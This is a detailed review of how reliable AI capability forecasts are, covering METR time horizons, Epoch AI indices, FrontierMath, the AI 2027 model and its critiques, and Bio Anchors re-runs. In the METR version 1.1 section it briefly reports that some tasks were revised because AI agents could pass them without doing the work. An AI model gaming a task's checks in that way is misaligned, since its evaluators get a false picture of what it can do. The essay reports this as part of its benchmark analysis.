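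When a developer hasn't disclosed enough to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch AI can estimate it from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute is public, then finds the compute on the curve that matches the undisclosed model's score. For leading models of 2024, it used only reference models that were about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or better. If the undisclosed model is more efficient than the reference models, it needs less compute to reach the same scores, and the curve overestimates its compute.

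Each record in the database has a single confidence grade for compute, parameters and training data together, and the most uncertain of the three determines it. A "speculative" record may therefore contain a good compute figure next to a poor guess at the amount of data, which could mislead someone who filters the database by grade.

Even large errors in individual estimates may have little effect on a growth rate if they are independent, because overestimates and underestimates roughly cancel across many models. An error that all recent estimates share is more serious. If the estimates for 2023 were accurate but those for 2026 were all twice the true value, training compute that really grew fourfold a year would appear to grow fivefold.

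### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard from researchers at Stanford and other universities, rates AI developers on 100 indicators of disclosure. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition. It is hard to tell how much of the fall reflects a change in companies' behaviour, because the 2025 edition changed the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Companies disclosed less about training compute than about most other subjects. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14.

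According to Naam, OpenAI published monthly success rates for its models on real work inside the company, broken down by task length, and Google DeepMind followed with data for a single period. Naam calculates that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The task lengths Naam projects from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to each task, whereas someone who already knows the project may finish up to ten times faster. Naam criticises Anthropic for not releasing data of similar quality.

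### Dependence on one measure

Costa also counted the sources of the audit's 71 quantitative results and found that 52 came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 and only six from peer-reviewed publications. The 52 probably consist of a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of 26 systems. METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so the 52 results are closer to 26 measurements. Costa also uses each source's share of the results to calculate an effective number of equal sources, which is 1.85.

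This concentration partly reflects the sample, which Costa assembled for an analysis of METR's time horizons. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists a broader set of 59 benchmarks, which the group uses to compare 264 models. But forecasts built on time horizons, including the model behind AI 2027, do depend on METR's tasks, so any change METR makes to them affects the forecasts.

METR made a large change in January 2026, when it moved from version 1.0 to version 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring contained errors, or an AI agent could pass without doing the work. Tasks that take a human eight hours or more went from 14 to 31. These are the 50% horizons, in minutes, for the models with both values in METR's announcement:

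| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The older models' time horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, which makes the trend steeper. Costa fitted a line to the logarithms of seven systems' old and new horizons and found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would mean the new version had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, leaving the doubling time unchanged. With a slope of 1.206, one doubling on the old scale corresponds to about 1.2 on the new one. The old doubling time since 2023, 165 days, then becomes 165 / 1.206 = 137 days, close to the 131 days METR calculated. The ends of Costa's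 interval give 162 and 119 days.

Seven systems is a small sample. Leaving out one at a time gives slopes from 1.126 to 1.275, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from 1 would take about 31 systems. The same calculation on the seven models in the table gives a slope of about 1.26. The difference may be because Costa took the data in August, after METR had corrected a mistake that inflated recent models' horizons.

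The revision changes forecast dates even though no AI system has changed. A forecaster who extrapolates from Claude Opus 4.5 using version 1.0 and its doubling time would expect a model to reach a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, 505 days after Opus 4.5. Version 1.1 gives 380 days, about four months sooner. For a horizon of 167 hours, about a working month, the two versions give 846 and 650 days, a difference of more than six months.

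METR attributes the revision mainly to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs. It had no rigid rule for selecting tasks and thinks the new ones probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It also switched the software that runs the tests, which had a small effect. Most of the new horizons fall inside the old error bars, but this is limited reassurance because those error bars describe what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two versions share most of theirs. METR discloses that it had successfully timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and had estimated the times for the rest.

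### How much the analysis matters

Even with the tasks fixed, the horizons of the strongest models depend on how the analyst fits the curve. In March, METR removed a penalty that had mistakenly made every success curve too shallow, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. After this correction, METR (2026) tested the effect of altering the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though it passed more tasks in the altered data. Removing its occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so the curve dropped to 50% at a shorter task length.

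Excluding the publicly available tasks cuts the same model's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, largely because the model did very well on a handful of public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. According to the note, the choice of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty than any of this, often a factor of two in either direction.

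Forecasters can put more trust in the growth rate of METR's time horizons than in their current level, though a change of tasks can still shift both. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. METR, by contrast, suspects in its note that errors in the human times make the highest horizons too long. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, which could bias the growth rate.

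A steady doubling time may not mean steady progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By METR's figures, models crossed this easy range as their horizons rose from under 4 minutes with GPT-4 to 60 minutes with Claude Sonnet 3.7. Some of the rapid growth since 2023 may come from how the scale measures difficulty, and forecasters who extend the trend to longer tasks shouldn't assume the same boost.

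METR is changing its tasks again. METR (2026) reported in February that models had nearly exhausted the tasks in version 1.1, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented its next set of measurements. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Such tasks are closer to real research, but forecasters will need another link between versions to join the new results to the old series, preferably one based on more than seven systems.

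### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Combining many benchmarks makes a forecast less dependent on any single set of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the 59 benchmarks mentioned above. Few models have taken every test, so Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models that took several, according to its *FAQ*. Each model then gets one score, and results on harder benchmarks contribute more information to it. Epoch AI uses a model's best result on each benchmark across settings, such as how long it may reason, and excludes models with fewer than four results. The index therefore measures what models can do at their best, and a model that is good at only a narrow range of tasks may score low.

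On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI announced that it now calculates the index with a Bayesian model, which represents each unknown quantity as a probability distribution and updates it with the data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives two reasons for the change, better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. Epoch AI had earlier scored Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 (90% interval 142.6 to 147.3) and OpenAI's o3 at 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). A Bayesian model can give the probability that o3 is ahead, which readers can't work out from the two overlapping intervals because the models took many of the same tests and their errors may be related.

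Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, but that finding predates the new method. Anyone extending the trend should first check it against the recalculated scores. They should also save a copy of the benchmark list, because Epoch AI's page shows only the current list, which may differ from the one used in an older forecast.

The index isn't independent of METR either. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, that means a doubling every 130 days, almost exactly the 131 days that METR found for 50% horizons. The match isn't confirmation from a second source, because the rule comes from models that METR had measured, and METR's time horizons are one of the index's 59 benchmarks.

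### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024. OpenAI had funded it, but Epoch AI didn't disclose this until December, around the time OpenAI announced a record score for o3. In January 2025 Epoch AI said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and acknowledged that it should have negotiated harder to be open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and it withheld some problems as a check.

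None of this shows that OpenAI's score was inflated. But a developer with the problems could use them to choose between training methods, even if it never trained on them, which would give it an advantage over rivals without access. Comparing scores on the held-back problems with scores on the rest would help detect such an advantage. Sarma and colleagues recommend test sets with strict access controls, managed by organisations outside the leading AI companies, partly because leading benchmarks often saturate within two years.

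The problems themselves also needed correction. Epoch AI reports error rates of 43% for Tiers 1–3 of the original version and 40% for Tier 4, the hardest problems, and has since introduced a second version. Where the index still uses scores from the first version, Epoch AI rescales them so that the highest achievable score becomes 100%. The highest achievable score on Tiers 1–3 was 57%, so a raw score of 40% becomes 70%. If a model has results on both versions, the index uses only those from the second.

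This affects any forecast that gave a FrontierMath score without naming the version. A prediction that no model would pass 60% on Tiers 1–3 would have been right on the original version, however good the models became.

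## Outside scrutiny of the AI 2027 timelines model

Even with good data, a forecaster has to choose a model, and outsiders can check that choice only if the model is public. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published its timelines model in April 2025 alongside AI 2027, its scenario of automated AI research. Outsiders then found bugs and weak assumptions, and correcting them moved the median date in one version of the model by more than two years.

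### What the group published

*AI 2027*, whose lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, came with five research supplements and the simulation code. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote the month-by-month story. Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks.

The timelines supplement forecasts when the leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic each supplied their own parameter values, so readers can see where they disagreed. Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would need an 80% time horizon of ten years of human work, to allow for the limits of METR's tests, while Jurkovic assumed a month and a half.

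Lifland's parameters gave a median of August 2027 in one version of the model and December 2028 in the other. His own median was 2030, because he expected the model to have flaws he didn't know about. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the supplement, had a median of 2032, about five years later than the milestone occurs in the story. The chart at the top of the supplement shows FutureSearch's forecast next to the authors' own results.

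In the story, superhuman coders arrive in March 2027. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland explained that the story's pace was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication that median had moved to 2028, but the authors still considered 2027 the most likely year. A long tail of late dates can put a forecast's median after its most likely year.

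### How the model worked

The simpler version extends METR's trend. It starts from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability, the figure for the best model of early 2025, and calculates how long the horizon will take to reach the forecaster's threshold. It then adds some months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and shortens the wait to account for AI helping AI researchers. The program repeats the calculation many times with random values from the ranges the forecasters chose, which produces a probability for each date.

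Much depends on the shape of the trend. In exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long. Lifland put 45% on superexponential growth, which here meant that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6, so n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months

Ten doublings turn 15 minutes into 256 hours, close to Jurkovic's threshold. They would take 45 months at a constant rate but take about 29 on this curve. As the number of doublings n grows, 0.9^n approaches zero, so the total time stays below 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, however long a horizon the forecaster requires.

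The table gives the number of months until AI reaches each forecaster's threshold, before any adjustment for AI's help with research. It uses a 167-hour working month, which puts Lifland's threshold about 16.3 doublings away.

| Each doubling takes | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold | Upper limit for any threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same time | 45 | 73 | none |
| 5% less | 36 | 51 | 90 |
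| 10% less | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% less | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Lifland's time-horizon threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. Reaching it takes 28 more months if the doubling time is constant, but only 8 more if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, as the model assumes. The assumed curve therefore leaves the forecasters' large disagreement with little effect on the forecast date.

Adjusting for AI's help with research brought the forecast dates even closer. The model multiplied the speed of algorithmic progress by about 1.1 at the start and, with Lifland's values, by 8.5 once superhuman coders arrived. It averaged this multiplier with a second multiplier for compute, which stayed at 1 on the assumption that better algorithms wouldn't speed up the supply of chips.

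AI 2027 prefers the second version, called "benchmarks and gaps". It starts by forecasting when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. It then extends time horizons to a lower threshold and adds time for the remaining gaps, such as working on larger and more complex software. The forecasters estimated these gaps directly. At their central values, the horizon step takes about 18 months and the gaps take about 24 more.

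### The growth curve

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym, is almost as long as the supplement. It turns the code's rules into equations and plots what they imply. Lifland checked a draft for factual errors and posted a first reply within hours. The AI 2027 team replied in more detail later that year.

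titotal thought the authors had barely justified the superexponential curve. One of their arguments was that companies now release models sooner after training than they used to. titotal pointed out that this suggests slower progress. Suppose one model waited seven months for release and a later one waited only one month. If the releases were two years apart, the models themselves were two and a half years apart. Lifland agreed and removed the argument.

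AI 2027 had also cited METR's finding of faster doubling in 2024 and 2025, but a one-off boost or a new constant rate would fit that finding equally well. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. The fits were almost indistinguishable, yet by 2030 one curve gives an infinite time horizon and the other gives a horizon of a few months. The AI 2027 authors liked this demonstration and agreed that the recent data were weak evidence.

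The AI 2027 forecasters kept the superexponential curve despite the criticism. They conceded that their reasoning had been underdeveloped, but after more thought they decided that superexponential growth deserved a probability above 45%. Their main argument is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If developers can build such a system with finite effective compute, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The forecasters also expect skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, which matter most in long tasks, to carry over between tasks better than specialised knowledge does.

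The original supplement had expressed doubt that horizons would ever become infinite, because METR measures absolute success and even a very capable system might fail more often on longer tasks. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't establish when the speedup starts or how strong it is. Lifland later estimated how hard successive doublings would be before working out what his estimates implied for the model. They implied that the curve is too aggressive at short horizons, but he kept it because he couldn't find a better one that was equally simple.

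### Past data and starting values

titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were speeding up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. The superexponential curve also fitted METR's earlier measurements badly.

The cause was largely a bug. Lifland had meant the extra speed from AI to grow by a constant percentage, from 0.1 to 7.5. The code instead applied this growth to the whole multiplier, from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the multiplier should have been

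1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

but the code used √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06. Fixing the bug delayed the median by nine months. It also made the superexponential curve fit the past much better and the exponential curve fit it worse. The authors admitted that the improved fit was partly luck, because they hadn't run the model backwards before publishing it. If they had, they would have found the bug. This is a good argument for the backtest on Costa's list.

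Another objection was that the model treated both the 15-minute starting horizon and the 10% reduction in each successive doubling time as exact. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for superhuman coders was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035. The change adds about 36 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, these would take 13 years, but on the superexponential curve all the doublings, including the added ones, still take less than 45 months in total.

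The authors replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. Under that rule, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its first doubling. This is a reasonable defence of the curve, although the published program didn't include the rule. They also thought uncertainty about the 15-minute starting horizon would make little difference. That seems right for realistic errors, since a factor of two is only one doubling.

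Fixing the reduction at 10% was more serious. As the table shows, setting it to 5% would delay the date for Lifland's threshold by 14 months, and 15% would bring it forward by 9 months. Lifland had already given this parameter a range in an update that went up on the website in early June. The update also included other changes that moved the two versions' medians to 2029 and 2030. He apologised for not announcing it. titotal welcomed the range but criticised the update for adding equations and parameters that the write-up hardly explained.

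### The write-up and the public graph

Some of the model's labels were misleading. The "exponential" option wasn't exponential in calendar time, because the adjustment for AI's help sped up growth under that option too. The model's authors agreed that the label was confusing and added a qualification.

The account of RE-Bench caused a sharper dispute. The supplement described fitting a curve to past scores, but the code instead used dates that Lifland and Jurkovic had forecast themselves. The fitted curve gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal first called the write-up false on this point, but withdrew this and apologised after learning that a table in the supplement listed the forecasters' dates. The authors clarified the text but defended using judgement to adjust a fit.

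The forecasters also defended guessing the highest score that AI could reach on RE-Bench, which titotal considered impossible to infer from the data. When titotal estimated that maximum from the data anyway, the fit put it at around 0.5, implying that scores had almost peaked. Lifland replied that known solutions already scored 1.0, so a guess was better than that fit. His objection was reasonable, but he also accepted that RE-Bench might not belong in the model, and the forecasters later dropped it.

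The best-known graph was also wrong, because its curve, which rose through METR's measurements towards superhuman coders in 2027, didn't come from the timelines model. In the graph's caption, each doubling got 15% easier, rather than 10% as in the model. The original version also placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose results would have made the fit look worse. Kokotajlo and Alexander posted versions of the graph with newly released AI models added, as tentative support for their prediction.

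Lifland compared the curve with simulated runs in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, and agreed that the curve didn't represent them. Months later the authors found another bug. The code had made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself. They published a revised graph that includes real model runs. They also said that the faulty curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run, so a correct graph would have made the new results look like stronger support for the model. Even if so, readers had been comparing those results with a curve that couldn't confirm or refute the model.

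### What the critics changed

The AI Futures Project paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each. Lifland at first didn't expect titotal's critique to move his overall median much, then added that it might. Changes made in response to the two critics, along with a few smaller fixes the authors made on their own, moved the median in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors still considered 2027 a serious possibility.

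The two sides also disagreed about whether a model this rough deserved so much attention. titotal objected to people treating "shoddy toy models" as rigorous research and basing life decisions on them, and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland considered it the least bad model available, and thought publishing it let others criticise and improve it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben West asked what better model titotal would use. Gregory Lewis replied that people who use models should combine many different ones and give this one very little weight.

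The critic titotal suspected that the charts and apparent rigour helped the story spread. The AI 2027 team replied that the story had gone viral but the timelines model hadn't, and that they had been open about their uncertainty. Both accounts are plausible. Publishing the code may have led readers who never opened it to trust the forecast more, but titotal could not have shown how the model worked without it.

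### The model that replaced it

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). It replaces the two earlier versions and forecasts an "automated coder", AI that can do all of a company's coding work. It then models AI's progress in choosing and interpreting experiments, and finally the growth of AI that improves itself. Visitors to its website can change the parameters, including the one that sets whether growth is exponential or superexponential.

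The new model's forecast for full coding automation was three to five years later than the original's. Most of the shift came from better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, particularly before coding is fully automated, and less came from new evidence about AI. Someone who followed AI news but not the modelling would have had little reason to expect such a large change.

Lifland and Kokotajlo still adjusted the model's results by judgement. Lifland moved his median date for an automated coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, citing possible shortages of training data and possible mistakes he hadn't found. Kokotajlo intuitively favoured earlier dates but mostly deferred to the model.

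In February, Thomas Kwa examined the new model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) and counted 33 parameters. He found that changing one of them, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling becomes, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter replaced the 10% figure that titotal had criticised. Kwa doubted that anyone could estimate its value well, because time horizons are too poorly defined.

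Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. AI automates a growing share f of research tasks, and people remain the bottleneck on the rest. If people concentrate on those remaining tasks, work gets done 1/(1 − f) times as fast, which is twice as fast at 50% automation and 100 times as fast at 99%. The model's median date for 99% automation is in 2032. Kwa concluded that the larger model's results were fairly robust to simplification.

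Kwa's result is some reassurance that complexity alone wasn't producing the early dates. It is weaker as independent confirmation, because he started from the AI Futures Model and took many parameter values from existing models and conversations. He spent about 15 hours on the project. He thought a backtest was probably not feasible because AI had automated so little research before 2025.

### Back towards earlier dates

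By April 2026 the group had reversed direction and was forecasting earlier dates. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had switched to METR's revised measurements, added new models, and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland).

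Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new rate. The judgement is understandable, but a reader who saw only the new date might have attributed the whole change to measured progress.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again and changed how it produced them. It acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about superexponential growth. titotal had raised similar concerns 14 months earlier. The group now also extrapolates AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It gives uplift the most weight.

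The simplest uplift calculation has only three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently made programmers 2 times as fast, that the excess over 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The wait is then

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which gives about May 2028. The current uplift is hard to measure, however. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 in an internal survey, while METR had found between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study whose results it considered biased downwards. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value. With that value and the same doubling time, the wait grows to 44 months and the date moves to 2030.

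All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the parameters for each method, and the group acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift parameters. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster, thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

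The August update also redefined the forecasts to assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without delays such as a government slowdown. The group's earlier documents had implied that its forecasts allowed for such delays, but some of the forecasters had already been excluding them. Dates from before and after August may therefore rest on different assumptions, and it isn't clear from the earlier dates which assumption each forecaster made.

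### How newspapers read the changes

The December model attracted press coverage, much of it wrong. *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists errors in *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *Inc*, the *Daily Mirror* and *The Washington Post*. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Four of the five outlets compared 2027, which had been the most likely year in the earlier forecast, with the new model's result at its median parameter values. They presented that result as Kokotajlo's view, although the parameter values were Lifland's.

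A fair comparison of forecasts over time uses the same person and the same statistic. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. A few years earlier, both had expected AGI much later. Kokotajlo put it around 2050 in early 2020, and Lifland put it at 2060 in 2021.

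The group had stated on the model's website that the displayed dates used Lifland's parameters. After the articles appeared, it changed the default to Kokotajlo's because journalists were attributing the numbers to him. It also published a table that separates most likely years, medians and runs at median parameter values, and acknowledged that it hadn't reported some of these prominently. The new default makes journalists less likely to attribute the numbers to the wrong forecaster, but visitors may still mistake one forecaster's settings for the whole group's view.

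Specialists can make the same mistake. Sarma and colleagues describe Kokotajlo as shifting from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. But according to his group's own record, his median forecast had already moved away from 2027 in February 2025, before AI 2027 came out.

### RAND's judgement on independent validation

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues conclude that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results of influential AI forecasting models, find coding errors in them or test alternative assumptions. This is too strong as a description of AI 2027, because titotal had reconstructed the model's curves, found a consequential bug and tested other growth curves months before the review appeared, and Kwa had examined the successor model.

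Much of the judgement still holds, though, because of the word "systematically". titotal worked in their spare time, concentrated on one supplement out of five and decided not to examine the June update in depth. The second bug in the public graph remained after the critique until the authors found it themselves. Nobody had a duty to check the model. titotal did so only because AI 2027 kept spreading, and a less famous forecast might have attracted no critic. The scrutiny of AI 2027 fell short of what Sarma and colleagues want, which is for standing institutions, independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, to check models and compare them with outcomes as evidence comes in.

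The case also can't establish whether review made the forecast more accurate. If an automated coder, treated here as equivalent to a superhuman coder, arrives in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median as of April 2026), the original median of August 2027 would be about 11 months too early and the corrected median of November 2029 about 16 months too late. The version with the bugs would have been closer because the bugs happened to offset other errors that pushed the date back. The arrival date therefore wouldn't prove whether the corrections were mistakes or improvements. It is also impossible to know what the authors would have fixed without titotal, since they were already revising the model before the critique came out.

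## Re-running old compute forecasts with measured inputs

Readers can check part of a forecast before its target date if they can run the forecaster's model. They replace each assumed input with the value researchers have since measured and see how far the predicted date moves. Climate scientists test old models this way. In AI, the obvious candidates are Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report, written for Open Philanthropy in 2020, and the model Tom Davidson built on it in 2023.

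Suppose T is the year a milestone arrives and F is the year the model gives for a set of inputs. The forecast's error then has two parts:

T − F(assumed) = [F(measured) − F(assumed)] + [T − F(measured)]

The first bracket is input error, which a re-run can estimate. The second is model error, or whatever the formulas get wrong or leave out, which nobody can calculate until the milestone arrives.

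### What Cotra and Davidson published

Cotra asked when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To estimate the compute required, she asked how much computation had "trained" the human brain and gave six answers, or anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) lists their central values and the weight she put on each:

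| Anchor | Compute required (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% of the probability covers the possibility that all six anchors are too low. The horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. It ranges from one second to about 17 minutes in the short case and from 12 days to 32 years in the long one. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time since the first neurons, each computing as much as a nematode worm.

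The growth rates were simpler. From 2025, Cotra had the price of compute halving every 2.5 years, spending on the largest training run doubling every 2 years, and better algorithms halving the compute needed every 2 to 3 years. Taking 2.5 years for the last of these, effective compute grows each year by a factor of

2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2) × 2^(1/2.5) ≈ 1.32 × 1.41 × 1.32 ≈ 2.5

Cotra also set limits on this growth, such as a cap on spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

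Davidson assumed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would require 10^36 FLOP with 2022 methods, and that AI able to do the easiest 20% of them would require 10^32. He replaced Cotra's fixed growth rates with a feedback loop in which money and researchers improve chips and software, AI automates more tasks, and its work then speeds up the research. In his model, investors notice once AI can automate 6% of tasks, and spending accelerates. Davidson's best-guess settings give full automation in 2040. The often-quoted median of 2043 seems to come from his runs with randomly sampled inputs.

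### How fast effective compute grew

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander revisited Cotra's report. By his account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The 10.7 combines 3.6-fold annual growth in physical compute (the same number as the forecast for effective compute) with a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency. Alexander relied on John Crox, who had re-run Davidson's model in 2025 with measurements from Epoch AI. But Crox's own write-up gives growth of about 2.5-fold in the original model and about 12-fold in reality.

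The original inputs support Crox's lower figure for the assumed rate. Cotra's rates from 2025 multiply to 2.5, as shown above. In Davidson's default settings, world output grows by 3% a year, the share of it spent on chips by 19%, and the share of computing used for training by 55%, which multiply to 1.9. Software improves by a factor of 1.23, which raises the total to 2.3, and slow progress in hardware accounts for most of the rest. Alexander's 3.6 may include the faster growth that Cotra expected before 2025.

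The measured rates differ because the growth of physical compute can be estimated in two ways. Epoch AI's estimates for actual training runs showed growth of about 4.6-fold a year. Multiplying its yearly growth factors for spending (2.6) and compute per dollar (1.35) gives only 3.5, close to Alexander's number. Crox noticed the mismatch and used a range of 4 to 5.

Alexander puts the distance from the AI of 2020 to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10^12. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, covering that distance takes 12 / log₁₀(g) years:

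| Source of the growth rate | Growth per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed, from the original inputs | 2.5 | 30.2 |
| Assumed, according to Alexander | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| Alexander's figure with only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 | 13.1 |
| Measured, according to Alexander | 10.7 | 11.7 |
| Measured, according to Crox | 12 | 11.1 |

Correcting algorithmic progress from 1.3 to 3.0 removes 8.5 of the 9.9 years of error with Alexander's figures, which supports his claim that it was the main mistake. But physical compute matters almost as much with Cotra's original inputs, because her assumptions about prices and spending multiply to growth of only 1.9x a year.

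This comparison is a little unfair to Cotra, who applied that rate only from 2025, after an expected surge. She forecast a billion-dollar training run in 2025, which would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP at her price for that year of about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released that year, is 5 × 10^26. In the comments on his retrospective at Astral Codex Ten, Alexander singled out this forecast as almost exactly right. Some of that accuracy was luck, because two errors had partly cancelled out. Cotra revised both inputs in 2022, raising her estimate of compute per dollar nearly tenfold and becoming less confident of a billion-dollar run by 2025.

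Her prediction of slower growth after 2025 has been tested for less than two years. Crox's re-run doesn't show whether she is right either, because a model that runs to 2030 on "measured" growth rates still assumes they will last. He allowed for some slowing, because continuing the trend past 2030 would require data centres costing each leading company hundreds of billions of dollars.

### The input Cotra had studied least

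Cotra had warned readers that, of her model's four main components, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". Her main source on the subject was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. They measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less than AlexNet itself, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

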